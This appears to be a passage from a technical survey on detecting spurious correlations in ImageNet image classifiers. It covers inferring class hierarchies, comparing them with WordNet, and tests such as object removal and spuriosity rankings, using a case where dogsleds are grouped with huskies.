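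The objection to "aquatic bird" as a description of bustards seems right. Whether "game bird" is correct depends on the purpose of the hierarchy, because the term refers to birds that people hunt, while zoologists put bustards in their own order, separate from pheasants and grouse. Either way, the disagreement is a reason to doubt the reference taxonomy, not a sign of bias in the classifier.

But a placement can be reasonable even if the classifier relied on the wrong features. Partridges and prairie chickens live in open country, as bustards do, so photographs of all three may show the same dry grass. If InternImage groups these birds by the grass, it has a background bias, but readers of the tree wouldn't suspect it because the grouping looks sensible.

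Interpreting the tree also requires knowledge of the classes. The tree departs from WordNet for both the bustard and the sleds, but the researchers treated one departure as a correction and the other as a possible bias because of what they already knew about birds and sleds. Someone who uses the method on unfamiliar classes, such as types of tissue or machine parts, would need an expert to make that distinction.

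### Which model the tree describes

The October 2024 preprint is inconsistent about where the tree came from. According to the text, Palumbo and colleagues used InternImage, but according to the captions of the ImageNet drawings, they used L2H-TURTLE, the combination from the clustering experiments. They report a time of 5.27 minutes for running that combination on ImageNet-1K, so both sets of logits existed.

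The difference would change how to interpret the snow branch. In the researchers' other TURTLE trees, each leaf is a cluster named after its most common label, so a leaf called "dogsled" could include many pictures of dogs. An odd merge in such a tree would reflect the clusters and the pre-trained features, not a classifier that had learned the ImageNet labels.

The text is probably correct. It presents the case study as a demonstration on a supervised classifier, and the captions repeat the wording used for the CIFAR-100 and Food-101 trees, which suggests a copying mistake. Counting the leaves for each class would show whether it is, because a classifier's tree has exactly one leaf per class, while a class can be the most common label in several of TURTLE's clusters or in none.

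Even if the model is InternImage, the case study doesn't specify which version. The largest versions can be trained very differently from an ordinary ImageNet model. InternImage-H, for example, was first trained on 427 million images from public datasets, most of them gathered from the web. Networks with the same design can rely on spurious correlations to different degrees depending on their training, so anyone trying to reproduce the snow branch would need to know which version to use. If the case study used a version trained like InternImage-H, the link between dogs and sleds may also have come from images outside ImageNet.

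### The researchers' claims and later work

In the preprint's conclusion, Palumbo and colleagues write that the case study can reveal potential biases of the model and ambiguities in existing categories. They acknowledge that someone still has to inspect the tree to learn from it, and suggest that future work could automatically choose the levels with the most meaningful groups. They tested only image data.

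Finding biases was not the main claim of the paper, which appeared in July 2025 at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The abstract said only that the method could recover "meaningful hierarchies" from an ImageNet classifier. In a summary for general readers on the conference website, Palumbo and colleagues also say that the approach can be valuable when labels are available, and don't mention biases.

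No one appears to have published a replication of the ImageNet tree. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) cites the work as evidence that flat classifiers contain hierarchies. It also reports a small experiment on a ResNet-34 with 80.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which compared the official hierarchy of 20 superclasses with 1,000 versions in which the classes were randomly swapped. The network's errors were concentrated at particular depths of the official hierarchy but not of the random ones. This supports the general idea that errors follow a hierarchy, but it doesn't test L2H or its outliers, because the experiment started from a hierarchy that people had made.

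Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, come closer to automating the inspection. They studied 13 models that, like CLIP, match pictures with text. They represented each class by the average of its feature vectors, built a tree with agglomerative clustering, and named each node after the WordNet entry whose text matched it most closely. They mention that such trees could expose biased groupings, such as a model putting men and women together mainly because of their hair and not because both are people.

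The automatic names are not always helpful. In a tree of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, built from the images alone, the model SigLIP grouped birds with deer, and the procedure named the node "avifaunal", meaning related to birds. The name leaves out deer and doesn't explain why the two classes were merged, so a person would still have to look at the photographs.

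## Comparing an inferred tree with WordNet

Someone looking at a circular drawing with a thousand leaves will notice a sled among dogs but may miss many subtler oddities. A computer can check every pair of classes by measuring how far apart they are in the inferred tree and in a reference taxonomy such as WordNet, then ranking the pairs by the difference. The top-ranked pairs, which are much closer in the inferred tree than in WordNet, are the ones to inspect.

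### Ranking pairs of classes

The two distances need a common scale. Counting the steps between two leaves doesn't provide one, because WordNet is much deeper for dogs than for coral reefs, and the depth of an inferred tree depends on the algorithm. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, mainly use a distance based on information instead. Each of the $N$ classes gets a probability of $1/N$, and each higher node gets the total probability of the classes beneath it. The information of a node is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. The distance between two classes is the information of a single class minus that of their lowest common ancestor. If the ancestor has $n$ classes beneath it, this simplifies to

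$$d = \log_2 N - \log_2 \frac{N}{n} = \log_2 n$$

The distance is 1 for two classes that share a node with no others, and about 10 for two ImageNet classes that meet only at the root. If $n_W$ is the number of classes beneath the pair's lowest common ancestor in WordNet, and $n_M$ is the number in the inferred tree, the difference is

$$\Delta = \log_2 n_W - \log_2 n_M = \log_2 \frac{n_W}{n_M}$$

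Dogsled and Siberian husky, for example, meet in WordNet only at "whole", because one is an artifact and the other an organism. At least 932 of the thousand classes are beneath "whole", so the WordNet distance between the two is about 9.9. If the smallest branch containing both in the inferred tree has eight classes, their distance there is 3, and the difference is 6.9. In the table, 932 and 59 (the number of bird classes in ImageNet-1K) are real counts, and the other numbers of classes are invented.

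| Pair | Classes beneath the WordNet node | Classes beneath the inferred node | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogsled and Siberian husky | 932 | 8 | 6.9 |
| Peacock and macaw | 59 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Ski and remote control | 128 | 512 | −2.0 |

A negative difference means that the two classes are closer together in WordNet than in the inferred tree. Such pairs are less useful for finding spurious correlations, which tend to make unrelated classes closer in the inferred tree.

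The ranking favours pairs from distant parts of WordNet. Two birds can reach a difference of at most 4.9, even if they are alone on a branch, while an artifact and an organism can reach 8.9. A peacock placed among parrots would therefore rank below many pairs of artifacts and organisms. Ranking the pairs separately within each large branch of WordNet would help. Listing merges instead of pairs would also help, since three vehicles merging with three dogs would otherwise fill nine places in the list with one finding.

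WordNet isn't strictly a tree. It lists "dog" under both "canine" and "domestic animal", for example, so two classes can have more than one lowest common ancestor. Researchers often remove the extra links first, and which ones they keep can change the ranking.

### Why agreement needs a baseline

An inferred tree can agree with WordNet partly by chance. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) shows how large this effect can be. It divides the ImageNet classes into 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others, and checks whether a network's answer is at least in the right group. ResNet-50 chose the exact class 79% of the time and the right group 97.7% of the time. When the classes were randomly assigned to three groups of the same sizes, it still chose the right group 87.6% of the time, because every exactly correct answer is also in the right group and many wrong answers land there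 by chance. The comparison is clearer among the wrong answers alone, about 89% of which stayed within the right WordNet group, against 41% for the random groups.

The natural baseline for an inferred tree is the same tree with its classes shuffled over the leaves. Suppose a tree has 125 branches of eight classes each. Shuffling would produce about 1,500 pairs in which an artifact and an organism share a branch. If the inferred tree has only 40 such pairs, it agrees with WordNet far better than chance, and the pairs are few enough to check by hand.

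This baseline is easy to beat, though, because nearly every ImageNet classifier separates artifacts from organisms. A stricter baseline would shuffle artifacts only with artifacts and organisms only with organisms, so a tree would also have to match WordNet in its finer branches to beat it.

### The shuffled-tree test on CIFAR-100

*Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* used shuffled trees in its June 2026 test of a ResNet-34. The reference taxonomy was CIFAR-100's hierarchy of 20 superclasses with five classes each. For each test image, the researchers took the network's probabilities and subtracted 1 from the probability of the true class. This gives the gradient that training uses to correct the logits. They then split the gradient into a part between superclasses and a part within them.

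For example, suppose the network classifies a picture of a maple and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "maple" and 0.3 to "oak". The whole error is then within the superclass of trees. If the 0.3 goes to "bus" instead, a third of the error is between superclasses and two-thirds is within them. Most of the error is still within superclasses because the whole 0.3 goes to just one of the five classes in the vehicle superclass.

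The researchers summarised the split by its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_d p_d \ln p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the share of the total error at level $d$ of the tree. With two levels, the entropy is highest, at 0.693, when the shares are equal. The real hierarchy had an entropy of 0.576, and the 1,000 shuffled ones averaged 0.632, with a standard deviation of only 0.001. These values correspond to about 74% and 67% of the error being within superclasses. The 67% is what one would expect if almost every mistake crossed between superclasses, like the one from maple to bus.

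An untrained network showed no difference between the real and shuffled hierarchies (p = 0.73), so the pattern comes from training, not the network's design. This is good evidence that the trained network's errors follow the superclasses more than chance would explain. But the researchers call the result preliminary. They tested only one network and did not infer a tree from it.

A single entropy value also can't identify an odd grouping. If the network relies on leaf colour to distinguish maples from oaks, its mistakes fall within the superclass of trees and make the agreement with WordNet look better. The entropy would also be low if most of the error were between superclasses, so readers need to check the shares themselves.

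### How closely classifiers match WordNet

Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, in *Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction*, compared whole inferred trees with WordNet. They linked neurons whose activity rose and fell together on test images, used these links to represent each class as a vector, and clustered the vectors. They then matched the clusters to WordNet categories, removed those without a match, and counted how many links between categories the two trees shared:

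$$F = \frac{2\,|E_t \cap E_e|}{|E_t| + |E_e|}$$

$E_t$ is the set of links in WordNet and $E_e$ is the set in the inferred tree. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical. Placing "German shepherd" directly under "dog" is an error if only direct links count, because WordNet has "shepherd dog" in between, but it is correct if links to more distant ancestors count too. The table shows the best scores for ImageNet.

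| Network | Direct links only | Links to all ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained VGG-16 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-152 trained with the hierarchy | 0.53 | 0.46 |

The trained networks clearly scored higher than the untrained one, but even the network that learned from the hierarchy reached only about half of the maximum score. These scores are also somewhat inflated, because they are the best from many clustering settings and the method chooses category names that fit WordNet as well as possible, which may be why an untrained network scores as high as 0.22. Horta and colleagues suggest next scoring each part of the tree separately, since a network might match WordNet well for dogs and badly for primates. Separate scores would be more useful for finding biases than a single score.

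Agreement with WordNet also depends on which similarities one measures. For the two ordinary ImageNet networks, similarities based on neuron activity had rank correlations with WordNet of 0.43 to 0.54. Filus and Domańska had found only 0.08 to 0.38 using the rows of the final layer.

*The Loss Kernel* is an even clearer example, because the network stayed the same. The method makes small random changes to a network's weights and checks which images' losses change together. When the changes were larger, an image's nearest neighbours tended to share its colour, but they were more likely to share its WordNet category when the changes were smaller. A poor match with WordNet can therefore come from the measurement rather than the classifier.

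### When the match arises

Networks learn the broad divisions of WordNet first. In the experiments by Malashin and colleagues, ResNet-50 needed 6 passes through the training data to reach 95% of its best accuracy on the groups artifacts, animals and others, compared with 64 for random groups of the same sizes. The other three networks they tested on ImageNet showed the same tendency, as did a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a language model that sorted texts into topics.

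The researchers also measured how well distances between classes in ResNet-50's features correlate with distances in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly during the first five passes, peaked at 0.6 midway through training, and then declined. They link the decline to neural collapse, which evens out the distances between classes.

So two copies of the same network can match WordNet to different degrees just because one trained for longer. If the match declines, the network hasn't necessarily picked up new spurious correlations. Networks start to learn the broad divisions early, which also helps explain why almost every class tree separates animals from artifacts.

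### Severe mistakes and shifted data

In the early years of the ImageNet competition, researchers also graded mistakes by how far the predicted class was from the correct one in the WordNet hierarchy. They largely abandoned this measure because it seemed to rank models in the same order as accuracy. Shi and colleagues revived it in 2024 to predict how well models would do on unfamiliar kinds of images.

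Their argument starts with spurious correlations. A model that recognises ostriches by their long legs and necks will probably mistake one for a flamingo or a crane. A model that relies on the grass in the background may mistake an ostrich for a lion, which is much farther from ostriches in WordNet. Severe mistakes on ordinary images could therefore be a warning that a model will fail when the background changes.

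They tested 36 models trained on ImageNet labels and 39 trained with text, such as CLIP. They measured each model's accuracy on ImageNet and the average WordNet distance between its wrong predictions and the correct classes, then correlated both measures with accuracy on five other datasets. The table gives the absolute values of the correlations.

| Dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Correlation with severity of mistakes |
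|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 (a new collection of similar photographs) | 0.980 | 0.582 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.275 | 0.903 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 0.140 | 0.883 |
| ImageNet-A (images chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong) | 0.094 | 0.839 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 0.522 | 0.956 |

The exception, ImageNet-v2, fits the argument. Its photographs resemble the originals, so a spurious cue that works on ImageNet probably works there too.

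However, much of the correlation on the other four datasets may come from mixing two families of models. The models trained with text tend to make milder mistakes and do better on unfamiliar images, and their larger and more varied training data could explain both. Within each family, ordinary accuracy already predicted results well on most of the datasets.

In a second, more direct experiment, Shi and colleagues trained new final layers on the features of six networks, with an extra reward for giving higher probabilities to classes close to the correct one in WordNet. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 6 percentage points for one ResNet-50 and by 1 to 2 points for the other five networks, and accuracy on ImageNet itself did not fall. This suggests that WordNet contains information about which features will still work on new images.

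They also replaced WordNet with hierarchies inferred from the models. For each of the 75 models, they averaged the features of every class and divided the classes into 2 clusters, then 4, and so on up to 512. The distance between two classes depended on the finest level at which they shared a cluster. When they used these hierarchies to grade mistakes, the average correlations were 0.66 to 0.93 on the last four datasets in the table, somewhat lower than with WordNet.

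An inferred hierarchy can therefore be good enough to rank models even if some of its groups are not valid, because a few groups based on background would hardly affect an average over thousands of mistakes.

### Meanings and appearances

The main objection to using WordNet as the standard is that it arranges classes by meaning, while an image classifier can use only their appearance. Many disagreements between the inferred tree and WordNet will therefore be harmless. For example, snakes and garden hoses are far apart in WordNet, but a classifier may group them just because they have similar shapes. WordNet's groupings can also be questionable as a matter of meaning, as with the bustard. When researchers used both kinds of tree to make predictions, trees built from a network's weights gave better accuracy than WordNet.

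This objection seems right. A large difference shows that two classes are closer than their meanings would suggest, but it doesn't show why. The ranked list is still useful for deciding which pairs of photographs to look at first, but the number of disagreements is not a measure of how biased a model is.

The opposite error is harder to fix. If a classifier relies on a spurious cue to group two classes that WordNet also puts together, the difference is close to zero, so the pair never reaches the top of the list.

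### Alternatives to WordNet

Alternatively, people could build a visual taxonomy by grouping the classes by shape, colour and texture. The snake and the hose would then be close in both trees and drop down the list. People would have to ignore typical backgrounds, or they too might put sleds next to huskies. They would also have to decide how much colour should count relative to shape, so two careful visual taxonomies could differ a lot.

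Researchers could instead ask many people which of three objects is the odd one out and calculate distances from the answers. A thousand classes form about 166 million sets of three, far too many to cover fully, but people could judge just the pairs at the top of the WordNet list, ideally with the objects cut out of their backgrounds. If people still find two objects similar, the classifier's grouping is probably harmless; otherwise, the pair is worth examining further.

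The easiest option is to compare several classifiers with each other. The average distance between two classes across the classifiers replaces their WordNet distance, and the list then shows pairs that are unusually close in one model. This removes most harmless visual similarities, because the snake and the hose should be close in other models too. Among Filus and Domańska's example networks, the link between "ski" and "snowmobile" would not stand out, but the one between "ski" and "chain saw" might.

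But models trained on the same photographs can learn the same spurious correlations. If every ImageNet classifier links huskies to sleds because of the snow, the link will look normal in the comparison. Including models trained on other data would help, though photographs from the web probably show many of the same combinations of objects and settings.

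## Testing whether a grouping reflects a spurious correlation

A ranked list of unusual pairs shows which ones to investigate, but any explanation of a pair starts out as a guess. InternImage may link snowmobiles to huskies because of the snow, or because dogsled pictures have dogs in them. Both explanations fit the class tree, so choosing between them requires falsifiable predictions about pictures.

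If snow causes the link between huskies and snowmobiles, a snowmobile in a showroom should get a lower husky score than one on a mountain, and an empty snowfield should raise the scores of both classes. If neither happens, the snow explanation is wrong, even if it fits the tree. It helps to write the prediction down first, because people can find an explanation for almost any set of photographs afterwards.

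The ordinary probability of "husky" falls whenever the classifier gives "snowmobile" a higher probability, even if nothing about the dogs has changed. L2H's masked probability avoids this by leaving out the top class. A control class is also useful. If cutting a hole in a picture lowers the scores of huskies and poodles equally, the change probably comes from the hole itself.

By 2023, researchers had developed four kinds of test for ImageNet classifiers. They designed all four for single classes, but small changes make the tests work on pairs of classes too.

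### Checking the labels

The easiest test is to check whether the second class is also correct. Researchers have relabeled ImageNet's validation images with every class that appears in each one, not just the official label. Peychev and colleagues used these fuller labels to sort the errors of 962 models. Their program tries possible explanations in a fixed order and stops at the first that fits.

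| Step | The program accepts the explanation if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overlapping labels | The answer means the same as the official label or something broader | "Tusker" for an African elephant |
| 2. Missing labels | The answer names another object in the picture | "Barn" for an ox in front of a barn |
| 3. Similar classes | Both classes are in the same hand-made group | "Cornet" for a French horn |
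| 4. Object not on the list | The picture shows something similar that has no ImageNet class | "Rock beauty" for another reef fish |
| 5. Unusual example | Experts had marked the picture as untypical | An oddly shaped whistle |
| 6. Spurious correlation | The answer often appears with one of the correct labels in other pictures | "Ski" for a ski mask in the Alps |

The first step works in only one direction. An African elephant with tusks is a tusker, but a tusker might be a boar, so "African elephant" is not always right for a picture labelled "tusker". The second step changed the official error counts the most, explaining up to 60% of a model's errors. Many of the confusions in a tree built from mistakes may therefore be correct answers.

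For the last step, the researchers collected 13,090 pairs of labels from 6,622 pictures with more than one label. They removed pairs of similar classes and pairs that appeared together only once, which left 1,019 distinct pairs. Anyone can check an odd grouping against such a list, but a match only shows that the two classes tend to appear in the same photographs.

The program is not very reliable at this step, since human experts agreed with only 7 of its 31 attributions. A positive result is therefore not enough to count as a finding on its own, but it is a reason to run the other tests.

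One can test a merge by applying the first two steps to runners-up instead of errors. This means taking the pictures that produced the merge, counting how many have the runner-up among their correct labels, then deleting those and rebuilding the tree. If the merge disappears, the classes were together because they appear in the same photographs. The main limitation is that few pictures can be used, since fuller labels exist only for the small validation set.

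### Removing the object

If a classifier still predicts "dog sled" after someone has erased the sled, it must be using something else in the picture. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) ran this test in *Hard ImageNet* on 15 classes, including dog sled, ski, snorkel, hockey puck, seat belt and balance beam.

They chose the classes using an earlier study of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate distortions of its input, which makes its internal features easier to interpret. For each class, people had judged whether each of the five features that contributed most to the logit responded to the object or to something else. They found that most features responded to the object in most classes, but that none of the five did in these 15.

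For dogsled, two of the five features responded to trees, two to dogs, and one to dogs in snow. This is probably the most direct evidence about what makes a network predict "dogsled", and it points to the dogs more than the snow, though it comes from a different network than InternImage.

Moayeri and colleagues paid online workers to outline the objects in 19,097 training images and 750 validation images. They then removed each object in three ways: turning its pixels grey, turning the whole rectangle around it grey, and covering the rectangle with a neighbouring piece of the picture. They tried the last two methods because the first leaves the object's outline visible.

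DeiT, a small vision transformer, still chose the official class out of all thousand more than half the time under all three methods. This was several times its rate on a comparison set of 20 more typical ImageNet classes. The rate for Swin, another transformer, fell from 81% to about 60% on the 15 difficult classes, but from 87% to between 19% and 30% on the typical ones. These rates are averages over each set of classes, so they don't show how often the models still chose "dogsled".

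A gentler version of the test adds the same amount of random noise to either the object or the background. For the 15 classes, noise on the background often reduced accuracy more than noise on the object, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

One objection is that a classifier has to choose some class, even for a picture with a grey rectangle in it. Moayeri and colleagues also measured the classifier's confidence in the original class and found the same pattern. The objection is weaker for dogsleds, because "Siberian husky" would often be a correct answer once the sled is gone.

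A better objection is that dogsleds are by definition pulled by dogs, so a team of dogs in harness is good evidence of a sled, even one outside the frame. The people who judged the features counted dogs as spurious because they are separate objects from the sled. That is defensible, but a person might also answer "dogsled" for a picture showing only the harnessed team. The classifier would be more clearly at fault if it gave that answer for a husky asleep on a porch.

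The objects in the 15 classes also tend to be small and off-centre. The usual cropping of ImageNet pictures sometimes removes them completely, so the classifier can predict the official label only from the surroundings. *Corner Cases* (2025) found that, across ImageNet, background cues are stronger in pictures where the object is smaller or farther from the centre.

Testing a grouping requires removing more than the labelled object. Erasing the sled shows whether "dogsled" depends on the sled, but finding out why "husky" is the runner-up also requires erasing the dogs alone, and then the sled and dogs together.

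### Showing the cue without the object

Erasing part of a picture produces an image unlike anything the classifier saw in training. To avoid this, Neuhaus and colleagues searched for real photographs that contain the cue but not the object, such as one of a bird feeder with no hummingbird.

They first had to find the cues. They divided the logit of each class into parts:

$$z_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$$

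Here $c_k$ is a constant, and each $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the contribution of one way the training pictures of class $k$ differ. For hummingbirds, one contribution was large for pictures with a bird feeder. A researcher looked at ten contributions for each of the thousand classes, which took about 13 hours, and a second person checked the suspicious ones. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

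For 100 of these features, each from a different class, they searched nine million photographs for pictures in which the relevant part was large. They kept 75 pictures per class, requiring that two people agree the cue was present and the object absent, and that at least two of four classifiers give the wrong answer.

Because the collection includes only pictures that had already fooled some classifiers, it doesn't show how often a bird feeder fools a classifier. It is more useful for comparing models. The researchers scored each model by the chance that a real picture of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a picture with only the cue, so a perfect score is 1.

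| Model | Trained only on ImageNet-1K | First trained on about 21,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 |

The larger dataset probably helps because it has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders and flags, so a network trained on it is less likely to classify a flag as a flagpole.

A model can score well on this test and still mistake the cue for the object. One ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for "quill", where the cue is handwriting, but it still answered "quill" for more than 70% of the pictures of handwriting without a quill. Its score was high because it gave pictures with real quills even higher probabilities. In the test for hockey pucks, the same model answered "puck" for every picture without a visible puck. Neuhaus and colleagues concluded that it had learned to recognise ice hockey but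 not the puck. Anyone using this test should therefore count the wrong answers as well as calculate the score.

The same division of the logit offers a way to remove a cue from the classifier instead of the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues subtracted the positive contributions of the spurious parts:

$$z_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = z_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\left(\alpha_l^{(k)}(x),\, 0\right)$$

where $S_k$ is the set of spurious parts for class $k$. In the network they had used to find the cues, this raised the average score from 0.630 to 0.763 and cost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. They didn't build class trees, but the method would suit one. If someone found a snow part in the logits of the vehicles and dogs, they could subtract it and run L2H again. If the merge remained, that part was not needed to produce it.

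### Comparing pictures with and without the cue

A classifier that depends on a cue may also miss the object when the cue is absent. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) measured this using existing, unedited ImageNet pictures.

The study of internal features was later extended to all thousand classes, with five features per class. People judged the 5,000 combinations of a class and a feature and found 630 of them spurious, spread over 357 classes. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. For example, a feature that responds to flowers is a good way to recognise a daisy but a spurious way to recognise a monarch butterfly.

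The researchers then ranked the pictures in each class by how strongly they activated its spurious features. The "spuriosity" of picture $x$ for class $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|} \sum_{i \in S(c)} \frac{r_i(x) - \mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

where $S(c)$ is the set of spurious features for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation keeps one unusually active feature from dominating. Otters in water come out near the top of their class, and otters on land near the bottom.

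The spurious gap is the accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation pictures of a class minus the accuracy on the ten lowest-ranked. Averaged over the 357 classes, this gap was positive for all 89 models tested, and accuracy was 10 to 30 percentage points lower without the cues.

The gaps also followed a similar pattern in different models. Their variance was 3.1 times larger between classes than between models, and the average correlation between two models' gaps was 0.69. Wang and colleagues concluded that the training data matters far more than the way the model is trained. This supports the worry that comparing several ImageNet classifiers will miss biases they share. It also makes results from other networks a better guide to InternImage, at least if InternImage learned mainly from ImageNet.

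Ten pictures are very few for judging one class in one model, because a single mistake changes the accuracy by 10 points. Pictures with and without the cue may also differ in other ways. If stronger background cues tend to come with smaller objects, as *Corner Cases* found, then the pictures with the cue are harder in one respect, and the gap may understate how much the classifier depends on the cue. Choosing pictures with objects of about the same size would help.

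### Spurious feature collision

In 15.7% of the classes that Wang and colleagues studied, the models did worse when the cue was present. The clearest case was "car wheel". The body of a car is a cue for this class because car wheels usually appear with cars, but accuracy was 54.2 percentage points lower for pictures with a strong cue than for those with a weak one. The car body is even better evidence for classes such as "sports car", so the classifier chose one of those instead.

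The researchers call this spurious feature collision, which happens when a cue for one class is tied more strongly to another. The conditions for it are common, since 63.8% of the 630 spurious features were also defining features of some other class.

An invented example shows how a collision can join two classes in a tree. Suppose a network has one feature for dogs and one for sleds. The class "dogsled" has a weight of 2 on the dog feature and 3 on the sled feature, "husky" has 4 and 0, and "bobsled" has 0 and 2. Consider three pictures in which the sled feature is always 1 and the dog feature increases from one picture to the next.

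| Picture | Dogsled | Husky | Bobsled | Answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sled without dogs (dog feature 0) | 3 | 0 | 2 | Dogsled | Bobsled |
| Sled with some dogs (1) | 5 | 4 | 2 | Dogsled | Husky |
| Sled with many dogs (2) | 7 | 8 | 2 | Husky | Dogsled |

The dogs increase the score for "dogsled", as one would expect from a spurious cue, but they increase the score for "husky" twice as fast. At first this changes only the runner-up, which is enough for L2H. With more dogs, the classifier makes a mistake, which would also appear in a confusion matrix. Both classes also have a positive weight for dogs, which brings their rows in the final layer closer together.

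Collision is therefore the mechanism most likely to join two otherwise unrelated classes. A cue that defines the second class raises its score a lot, while a background shared by many classes raises each of their scores a little. This is an inference from how the trees work, since Wang and colleagues did not build any trees. Nobody seems to have counted how many odd merges come from collisions.

A collision doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is wrong about the picture. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the pictures with the strongest cues contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of those with the weakest. In most of these "mistakes", the classifier may therefore have named something that is in the picture.

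The case is different if the cue defines neither class, or if the second object is missing. Neuhaus and colleagues found that jets of water appear more often in training pictures of fireboats than in those of fountains. As a result, the classifiers labelled many pictures of fountains "fireboat" although they contained no boat. Snow could have the same effect on snowmobiles and huskies.

### Results for multimodal models

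The studies from 2022 and 2023 mostly tested classifiers with a fixed list of labels. *SpurLens* (2025) applied similar tests to multimodal models, which are given a picture and a question and reply in words. It used the same 100 classes as Neuhaus and colleagues, but had the language model GPT-4 suggest 32 possible cues for each class instead of relying on people to find them.

For each cue, the method compares how often a model recognises the object in the 50 pictures where the cue is strongest with how often it does so in the 50 where the cue is weakest. The table gives the cue with the largest gap, in percentage points, for three of the five models. The classes are the first five of the hundred in ImageNet's numbering, so they were not picked as the worst cases.

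| Class | Qwen2-VL | Llama 3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tench (a fish) | Net, 10.0 | Reed, 22.0 | Reed, 5.3 |
| Great white shark | Boat, 7.3 | Fish, 18.7 | Fish, 14.0 |
| Indigo bunting (a bird) | Branch, 0.0 | Branch, 6.7 | Branch, 4.7 |
| Agama (a lizard) | Rock, 2.7 | Rock, 19.3 | Stone, 9.3 |
| American alligator | Turtle, 4.0 | Lily pads, 24.7 | Water, 17.3 |

The cues are plausible, and learning from text as well as pictures evidently didn't remove the problem. But some cues lost much of their effect. Neuhaus and colleagues had found that twigs were a harmful cue for indigo buntings in ImageNet classifiers, while here the largest gap for that bird was small in all five models. Newer models have since replaced these five, so the numbers are somewhat dated.

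Chance alone will also tend to make the largest of 32 gaps look impressive. If a model recognises 80% of the pictures whether or not the cue is present, a single gap based on two sets of 50 has a standard deviation of 8 points, and the largest of 32 could easily be 16 points. The solution is to choose the cue with one set of pictures and measure its gap with another.

*SpurLens* also looked for the opposite mistake, where the cue makes a model report an object that isn't there. For each class, it took 5,000 random pictures from the other 99 classes and compared those with and without the cue. It therefore automates versions of two of the four tests. For an odd pair in a class tree, one could ask a language model what the two classes might share and test each suggestion this way, though this would miss cues that are hard to put into words.

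### Testing the snow branch

No one appears to have published these four tests for the snow branch as a whole, or for the InternImage model it came from. There are partial results from other networks. Moayeri and colleagues included dogsleds but not snowmobiles or bobsleds, and they recorded whether the network still predicted the labeled class, but not whether the second-ranked class was a dog.

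The first test is to remove the class "dogsled" and its images from the table of logits and run L2H again, which requires no new pictures. If the snowmobile and the bobsled no longer join the dogs, dogsleds were the only link, and there is little left to explain. If they still join the dogs, the snow explanation becomes more likely.

The next step is to look at the fuller labels. Peychev and colleagues put dogsled, bobsled and snowmobile in one group of similar classes, and Siberian husky, malamute, Eskimo dog and three more breeds in another. They also list a picture for which both "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog" are correct. These groups fit the branch, so only the link between them needs testing.

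The table shows the result to expect from each test, depending on what causes that link. "The link" means that "sled dog" is the runner-up class for a picture of a vehicle, or the reverse.

| Cause | Fuller labels | Removing objects | Cue alone | With and without snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | Only one of the two classes is correct | The link remains for a vehicle on a plain background | Empty snow raises neither score | No change |
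| Same photographs | Both a vehicle and a sled dog are correct | The link disappears with the dogs | Dogs without a sled raise the scores of dogs only | No change if the same objects are visible |
| Shared setting | Only one of the two classes is correct | The link remains without dogs or vehicle | Empty snow raises both scores | The link is weaker without snow |
| Overlapping labels | Both are correct even for a single object | Both scores fall when that object is gone | Empty snow raises neither score | No change |

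The link between "dogsled" and "husky" most plausibly arises either because dogsleds and huskies appear in the same photographs or because their photographs share a setting. Removing the dogs from dogsled pictures should be the best way to distinguish these explanations. If "husky" is then no longer the second-ranked class, the dogs were responsible. If it still is, the snow or something else in the scene must be contributing.

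The comparison with and without snow could use pictures of snowmobiles in showrooms, dogsleds on wheels or bare ground, and huskies on grass. Each needs a matching picture of the same kind of object on snow, at a similar size. Fifty pictures in each set are barely enough, because if a dog is the runner-up for 60% of one set and 40% of the other, the difference is only about twice its standard error.

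When the test image shows only the cue, such as an empty snowfield, none of the thousand classes is correct, except perhaps "alp" if there is a mountain. The change in the scores therefore matters more than the top answer. A picture of the same field in summer would be a good control. If snow raises the scores for snowmobile and husky but not for bicycles and poodles, the classifier associates snowmobiles and huskies with snow.

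More than one cause may be at work. The dogs could explain why dogsleds are close to huskies, while snow explains the snowmobiles.

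## What class trees cannot show

The tests for the snow branch all start from a grouping that someone noticed in a tree. Many biases never produce an odd grouping, so a person reading the tree would have no reason to test for them. A grouping can also depend more on the clustering method or the training images than on the particular classifier.

### Cues that have no class of their own

The leaves of a class tree are classes, and ImageNet-1K has no class for bird feeders. If a classifier treats a feeder as evidence of a hummingbird, the tree has no "bird feeder" leaf that could appear next to the hummingbird leaf.

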